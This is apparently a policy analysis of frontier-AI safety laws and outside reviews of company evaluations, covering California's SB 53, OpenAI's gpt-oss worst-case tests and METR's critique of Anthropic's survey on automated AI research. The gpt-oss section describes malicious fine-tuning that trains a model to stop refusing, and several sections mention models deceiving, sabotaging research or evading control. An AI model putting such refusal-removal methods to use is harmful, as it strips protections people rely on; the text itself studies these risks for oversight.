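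Google published that report only after weeks of public protest, so a legal deadline is an improvement. Lawmakers have done much less to define what a good report contains.

### What SB 53 asks for

The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that only its own staff use.

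For each new model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can do this in an ordinary system card. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

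SB 53 does not require any particular test. A company only has to summarise the assessments its own framework requires, so a framework that requires little leads to a short summary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Most items on the STREAM checklist, such as a sample question, human scores and an account of elicitation, are optional under the law. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

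The rules on redaction are better, because readers at least know that something is missing. A company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers get no such warning when a company leaves a test out of its summary altogether.

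According to the committee, legislators addressed opponents' concerns about the bill by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would also have made companies' risk assessments of internally used models public, but legislators made them confidential.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

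The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53. Unlike the California law, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A single sentence would hardly meet that requirement, so New York may find it easier to challenge a framework with little detail. New York has cut its maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

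Illinois went further than either state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the independent audits that California dropped.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and most of them use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluations as necessary throughout a model's life, and its signatories accept that they will often need to match the state of the art. This is potentially tougher than California's requirement because it holds a company's tests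 to the best available methods as well as to the company's own promises.

| Law | Applies from | Outside scrutiny | What goes to officials in private | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required, but the company must disclose how much it used | Summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
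| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it | Answers to the Commission's questions and requests for information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

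Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out the European fines, which can be much larger than California's. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also have a model taken off the market.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived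 people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it called its own wording "ambiguous". In the model report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy.

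The defence therefore depended on ruling out long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's case for doing so was fairly weak, since the company said it had no definitive way to assess it. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the threshold, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of it, but a convincing case would have to address the point. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

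The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. On 10 February 2026, Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Why a vague promise is safer

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI's framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level of ability. The case would have been much weaker if the framework had been vaguer.

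Suppose one company promises to test every new model's hacking ability with ten attempts per task, and another promises "appropriate evaluations". Both run short of time and make only three attempts per task. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they ran the same weak test. The first company's lawyers will want to rewrite the promise in vaguer terms before the next release, especially since SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

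The law lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have clarified the disputed sentence before releasing the model, as both the Midas Project and Calvin said. So a company need not be bound by a specific promise for long, but it must publicly justify weakening one, which it can avoid by making only vague promises from the start.

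Companies' safety frameworks were already vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Most companies described important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

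Those totals look worse than they are, because nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores also cover only written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but promises little would score badly.

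It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Researchers could find out by scoring the same companies again on the same criteria after their lawyers have had a year or two to respond to the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic now set out some of their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. If the state can enforce only the legal document, a company could keep its more ambitious promises in the main policy and avoid fines for breaking them. It is unclear whether a court would accept this.

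### xAI's reports before and after the law

xAI's reports had a lot of room to improve, so they are a good place to look for an effect of the law. The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 had more human scores than the Grok 4 card of the previous August and mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, but it left out two comparisons in which the new model had done worse.

SB 53 can explain only part of this. It requires a company to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not to name them, and xAI disclosed about that much. The law doesn't require human scores, so it seems more likely that xAI included them because of the criticism in 2025 or an internal decision. It also doesn't require a comparison with the previous model, though it prohibits companies from misleading readers about catastrophic risk.

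The evidence is also mixed on timing, where the law should have had its clearest effect. xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, after California had enacted SB 53 but before it took effect. In 2026, the Grok 4.20 card came out after the model, and Grok 4.5 reportedly launched without one. xAI was therefore not reliably punctual even with a legal deadline, though neither case proves a violation, since a company can publish the required summaries outside a model card.

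### The case for a legal minimum

Supporters of SB 53 can accept all this and still think that a mediocre report from every large developer is better than good reports from a few. The legislature made a version of this argument in SB 53, writing that the leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Rankings and criticism have little effect on a company that doesn't mind looking bad. Most of the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted in 2025 did not submit a report. The reports required by SB 53 are harder for a large developer to refuse, because the attorney general can enforce the law.

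The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting violations to the attorney general. This gives the state a source of information that no ranking has, because some of these employees will know which tests the company ran and which bad results it left out. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed contractors from this protection, so outside testers working under contract probably don't have it.

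The legal minimum is very low, though. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that the strictest rules cover, and bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost more.

### Reports that only officials read

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The nonprofit examined how 13 organisations report the effects of their models after release. It did not study capability evaluations, but the laws on testing show the same trend.

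California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Models in internal use can be more capable than anything on sale, and OpenAI restricted its staff's work on Astra weeks before releasing it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly figures on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to include anything from the summaries.

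Officials might not make much use of the internal-use summaries either. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of safety incidents. The office must also collect the summaries and protect them from unauthorised access, but it does not have to check them. New York's version is a little better, because the office that receives the summaries may pass them to other government bodies, possibly including some with more technical expertise.

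The European Commission has gone furthest in dealing with companies privately. Since 2025, its AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the Commission's first tool of choice, and the Commission plans, if anything, to intensify them now that it can also issue fines. The talks might work better than public criticism because officials can ask follow-up questions and a company may be franker about a botched test when its competitors aren't listening. However, outsiders can't tell whether the talks have improved any company's tests.

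Illinois is trying a compromise with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent of these audits. The auditor gets unredacted copies of what the company has published under the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and even state officials get the redacted version.

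The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit should expose a company that skipped a promised test, but the auditor can't fail a company for a poor test that its framework allows.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that a state senator complained he could see nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Amendments then set out who may carry out an audit and what it must include, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet's members would prefer lighter rules, but its objection is reasonable. An auditor can verify "ten attempts per task" by counting, whereas almost anything might pass as "appropriate evaluations".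 Auditors who don't want to sign off on a guess could push companies to write more specific frameworks, or they could accept whatever the company did. Nobody will know which until the first audits appear in 2028.

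## An outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests before release

Illinois's auditors will have no say in how a company designs its tests, but in 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders for advice on its main safety test while it could still change the test. It was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an "open-weight" model that anyone can download. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied hacking by AI agents, sent recommendations. OpenAI published a summary of how it responded to them, and METR published its own account.

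### Could someone retrain the model?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters or cut off a customer, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the model. They can also train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), noted that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated the danger from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are little help in estimating what an attacker could do after training the model not to refuse.

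OpenAI therefore asked whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b until it reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The researchers tried to do this themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser and specialist material, and another to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

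The retrained biology model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the others. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas.

The biology conclusion relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, so a weaker model should be below High too. But Zach Stein-Perlman had complained in June that OpenAI never explained how o3's scores supported that verdict. If the verdict was wrong, a model slightly weaker than o3 could still reach High.

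OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. This finding is stronger because OpenAI had not retrained those competitors and so probably underestimated them. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on it alone, because a series of releases could each add a little and together push open models over a threshold.

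### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI had the reviewers check its method because few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability that had already been retrained in the same way. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with the paper's authors. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after the review, so the advice could still affect them. SecureBio also tested the retrained gpt-oss on its own questions, which independently checked some of the results but not the retraining.

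OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's abilities as a whole or advise on whether to release the weights. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result.

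A company preparing a release understandably wants advice it can use in time. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in July that more safety tests were necessary. But the High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, and 14 business days is hardly enough time to recruit novices, train them and watch them work in a laboratory. The limit therefore steered the reviewers towards better exam questions and better training for the model, and away from laboratory studies with novices, which would have given the most direct evidence.

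### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

FutureHouse created ProtocolQA by putting serious errors into published protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures. Each question describes the bad result a scientist would get by following the altered protocol, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple-choice. OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model has to come up with the fix itself.

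According to METR, ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a model had beaten them on ProtocolQA too, OpenAI would have had very little published evidence for a rule-out. METR therefore focused several of its recommendations on this test.

Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a median of 42 per cent and a "consensus" baseline of 54 per cent, with every model scoring below both. Wallace and colleagues also use 54 per cent, but describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, which is a different standard from a consensus of experts. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result here, because the models were below the median too, but it would matter for a model that scored 50 or 55.

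### The six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results were robust | Fixed problems with the test and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Retrain the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols containing deliberate errors to the training data | Implemented |
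| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing power per question | Published plots | Implemented |
| State what skills, data and computing power a low-resource attacker would have | Described the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability, before and after retraining | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
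| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria | Partially addressed |

The second recommendation probably improved the experiment most. A model might do badly at finding errors in protocols only because nobody has trained it to find them. OpenAI had o3 insert mistakes into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, and gpt-oss still did worse than the experts. The extra training makes the rule-out more convincing, since an attacker who tried the same thing would probably not get much better results.

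Correcting ProtocolQA after the robustness check made the models look safer because, according to METR, an earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also confirmed that the model never refused these questions, and added a second test of the same skill, TroubleshootingBench. For this test, scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratories that they had not found online or had changed substantially, then introduced errors, so a model can't have memorised the answers from a website. Twelve experts took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4 per cent. All the models scored below it.

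The plots show little benefit from extra computing power. On a multiple-choice biology test, OpenAI had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, and the score didn't rise. There is no such plot for ProtocolQA, where it would have been most useful. METR mentions only the biology plot, but the paper also contains plots for cybersecurity, including one for repeated attempts at professional-level challenges. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

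1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

This is the usual formula for *k* independent attempts, with an exponent, *α*, added because a model that has failed once often fails again in the same way. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

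The recommendations about the attacker and about refusals mainly improved the report. OpenAI described the attacker's abilities but put off estimating what such an attack would cost. The refusal results help readers understand the other scores. For example, on one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than the experts.

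### Eight, nine or eleven

METR wrote that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The card does not contain that figure. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. It did not give separate totals for each reviewer.

METR's own table adds up to eight. The ninth may be the request for clear threshold criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partially addressed. Alternatively, METR could have mistaken the nine urgent recommendations from all the reviewers for nine of its own.

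The totals are inconsistent in other ways too. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five. Even if all five were urgent, adding METR's six urgent ones gives 11, one fewer than the 12 OpenAI reported. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped or split some that covered several things. Outsiders can't tell, because neither organisation has published the full list.

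According to METR's table, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. It adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation and two of the six on additional tests. These choices are roughly what one would expect if OpenAI took the reviewers' priorities seriously and had less than three weeks to act, or if it preferred adjusting existing tests to building new ones.

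### What OpenAI refused

The model card gives reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations. None of them matches METR's six, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model produce several answers in every test and pick the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating them all. In cybersecurity, it had added at most four percentage points. That is a fair reason not to repeat the cybersecurity tests, but a weaker one for biology. The paper also lists as a limitation that picking the best of several answers might raise scores.

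Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, saying it measured something the other tests missed. That is probably true, but keeping it also made it easier to argue for ruling out High, since ProtocolQA was the one established test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The models also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that OpenAI kept ProtocolQA for this reason.

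The third recommendation OpenAI declined concerned an attacker who uses a stronger closed model and turns to gpt-oss only for questions that model refuses. The reviewer wanted a combined score for the two models. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all its test questions, because most of them are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a combined score would reveal little about real attacks. This seems right, but OpenAI is also admitting that most of the tests can't measure how much an open model helps someone whom a closed model has turned away.

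Going by OpenAI's count, it did not act on another eight recommendations and did not publicly explain why. It gave METR its reasons for the METR recommendations it declined, but METR published details of only the urgent recommendations and briefly mentioned one low-priority safeguard.

### The thresholds nobody outside could see

METR's remaining complaint was about how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. It wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to beat. Other companies' biology reports had the same gap. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threats and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered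 them.

Pre-registering a threshold means committing to it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards to get the answer they want. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63 per cent, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. A company that chose its baseline after seeing these results could describe the same model as better or worse than experts. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't rule it out on the basis of an internal document they haven't seen.

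A checkable commitment would need to specify the tests and their versions, how hard the testers will try to get the best performance, the scores that would affect the decision, and what happens if the results conflict. Outsiders would also need proof of when the company wrote it. OpenAI could deposit a copy with a reviewer or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Someone outside the company would eventually have to read the document and compare it with the decision.

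METR would ideally like companies to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, but it accepts that this is difficult when a company adds new tests. For example, OpenAI first used TroubleshootingBench on gpt-oss, so it could not have had a long-standing threshold for that test. As a compromise, METR suggests that companies update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

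OpenAI may have wanted to keep some room for judgement, which is defensible because a fixed score could force it to treat a harmless model as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless. But confidentiality is a poor excuse. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had already seen unpublished details of how OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, which seem more sensitive than a list of passing scores.

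### How far the review changed the tests

Few other cases have such a good record of what happened before and after outside criticism. OpenAI named the reviewers and credited their advice for specific changes, including the additional protocol training and an update to an outdated virology test. METR then checked the published paper against the requests it had made and disagreed with OpenAI about one of them. This record is much better evidence that outside scrutiny changed the testing than a company improving its report a few months after a critical article.

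Some of the changes might have happened anyway. Wallace and colleagues give a different reason for the protocol training, writing that early experiments had shown the model was furthest behind experts in this skill. Both explanations can be true, and METR's request may have confirmed a plan that OpenAI already had. TroubleshootingBench also required more than 100 protocols from scientists, a review by other experts and a round of human testing. That is a lot to finish in 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started before anyone recommended it.

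The draft that METR reviewed would help to settle this, but OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account, and METR removed a passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the draft with the published paper on how OpenAI responded to the request for clear threshold criteria, their most important unresolved disagreement. Readers know about the removal only because METR disclosed it. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a direct comparison of the two versions.

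The review did not change OpenAI's conclusion. It made the biology experiment harder to dismiss, but the reviewers had no mandate to say whether the results justified releasing the model, and METR explicitly did not assess that. Readers could easily mistake a review of the tests by three outside experts for an endorsement of the release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable review for a later model. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes no new worst-case experiments. The company had made the models from gpt-oss without adding any biological or cybersecurity data, and decided that its earlier work "cross applies". That decision is reasonable, because an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway.

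OpenAI's flagship models are closed, and the company no longer claims that the newest ones are below High in biology or cybersecurity. But its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Reviewers could examine that judgement much as they examined gpt-oss, and they would again need to know what result would have led OpenAI to conclude the opposite.

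## Two outside reviews of Anthropic's evidence on automated AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that none of its models could automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed that evidence in May and found it inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report on the same subject in November, it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic said they had not reached.

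### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives three reasons to worry about AI that does research by itself. A government or group that controlled a sudden burst of new technology could upset the balance of power. A model with dangerous goals could do unlimited damage if it also did most of the research. And AI that improves AI could speed up progress so much that many other risks arrive sooner.

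Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating research in any important field. The company used AI research as a stand-in for the other fields because it understands AI research best. It compared the model with an entry-level researcher or engineer at Anthropic, since a model that can't replace one of them presumably can't replace the whole staff.

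Anthropic would once have settled this with tests, but most of them had become too easy for Opus 4.6. In one internal set of tasks, a model has to improve machine-learning code and train small models, and Opus 4.6 got the top score or close to it on most tasks. A second set contained scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on. Its designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 could not be equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

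The model failed more than half of the 45 hard SWE-bench Verified problems that Anthropic used. This was weak evidence of a limit on its abilities, because OpenAI abandoned the benchmark the same month after finding serious faults in most of the difficult tasks it audited.

After Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, the test could no longer support the claim that the model was below a beginner's level, so Anthropic relied mainly on the people who worked with it. The score did not prove that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, since a model may do well on a small project with a clear goal and still struggle with a real one.

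Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought this was more than 50 per cent likely, which was its threshold. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Anthropic had deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users.

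The company also tracked how fast its models were improving. It thought progress had been fairly steady over the past year but had "low confidence" in this. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

### What 16 answers can show

Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no when first asked. If a share *p* of the whole technical staff would have said yes, the probability of getting 16 noes in a row is (1 − *p*)^16. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

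(1 − *p*)^16 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Up to about 17 per cent of the staff might therefore have said yes. Anthropic would have needed 59 answers, all of them no, to lower this bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

The actual result was weaker than that. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first, and Anthropic got to zero only by going back to those five people. If the first answers are taken at face value and the 16 are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with about 11 to 59 per cent of the staff not choosing the lowest answer.

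The share of staff who say yes is also different from the probability that the model can do the job. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a beginner at 2 per cent, Anthropic would have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. It would have reported the same if they had all said 45 per cent, although only the 2 per cent estimate would support a rating of "very low".

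A larger sample would not fix this, because the same range would still be possible if 1,000 people chose the same answer. It also wouldn't correct a mistake that many employees share. Shared mistakes are quite possible among colleagues who use the same tools and discuss them with each other.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each problem by how much it affected the conclusion. It calls the width of the lowest answer a significant issue and the sample size a minor one. This order seems right, because even a huge sample would not have fixed the first problem.

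METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards answering no. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. (ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards above those Anthropic was already using.) METR did not object to telling people what the survey was for. But the most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who read that label knew which answer the company expected.

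The follow-up had a similar problem, because Anthropic sent direct messages to only the five people whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the procedure could only shift the result toward less risk. Some of the other 11 people may also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic did not ask them.

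One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 noes, some of them only after a follow-up, and one missing answer. The correction only raises the bound from 17 to 18 per cent, but METR still rated the miscount a significant issue, and readers of the public report could not have found it.

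METR also doubted that employees can judge these things accurately. In one of its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, published in July 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same mistake in Anthropic's survey would make a model look more capable, so the trial doesn't suggest that the survey was too reassuring. Employees also had to guess how much more other people could get out of a model that they themselves had barely used, and METR was especially sceptical of those guesses.

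Two more objections did not concern the survey. The first was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. Progress could then be far faster even though the model could not replace those people. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

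Second, Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and experts perform in several sciences. Without such an argument, a model that was poor at AI research but very good at some kind of weapons research could go unnoticed.

### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself, and because the public had been using the model for months with no credible reports of it automating much of any dangerous science. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how Anthropic's staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

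So the conclusion was right, but largely for reasons that weren't in the report. This matters even if the model was safe, because the months of public use that could reassure METR in April came too late to help Anthropic decide in February. Public use also can't provide evidence about a model that a company never releases.

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections in response to the first:

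- Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to tools and supporting software, because the survey had asked only about modest ones.

The second correction matters more than it looks, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would turn a model into a researcher may still think an ambitious effort could. By leaving the word out, Anthropic had made its staff seem to rule out more than they had.

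Neither correction improved the survey, which was already over. For the next one, METR advised offering an answer such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Besides the survey, it suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its spending on different parts of the research.

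Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact it. It did neither.

### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers its models up to 15 July, including one known only as Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended to keep for internal use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of automated research than it had been in earlier reports.

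Anthropic still used staff opinions as evidence. thezvi noted that substantial numbers of engineers now said it might be possible to fully replace junior employees within several months. In discussing this evidence, he doesn't give the number of people asked or the answers they could choose from, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic took METR's advice on either. The engineers' answers do suggest that the questions weren't leading everyone to say no.

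The comparison with a beginner mattered less by then, because Anthropic was defending a different claim, that its models could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". thezvi agreed but called full substitution a high bar, which a model could miss even if it replaced every junior researcher in the company.

On METR's other points, the two reports compare as follows.

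| METR's point | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence on capability is too weak | Saturated tests and a survey of 16 staff | A new test, CoBench, and staff opinions |
| Track earlier signs of faster progress | Early-stage plots, held with "low confidence" | Trend in a capability index, and an estimate that research is faster but not twice as fast |
| Progress could speed up before full automation | Not part of the main argument | A doubling of the pace of progress is a threshold |
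| Show that AI research is a good early proxy | Assumed | Checks on robotics, biotechnology and several other fields |

### CoBench

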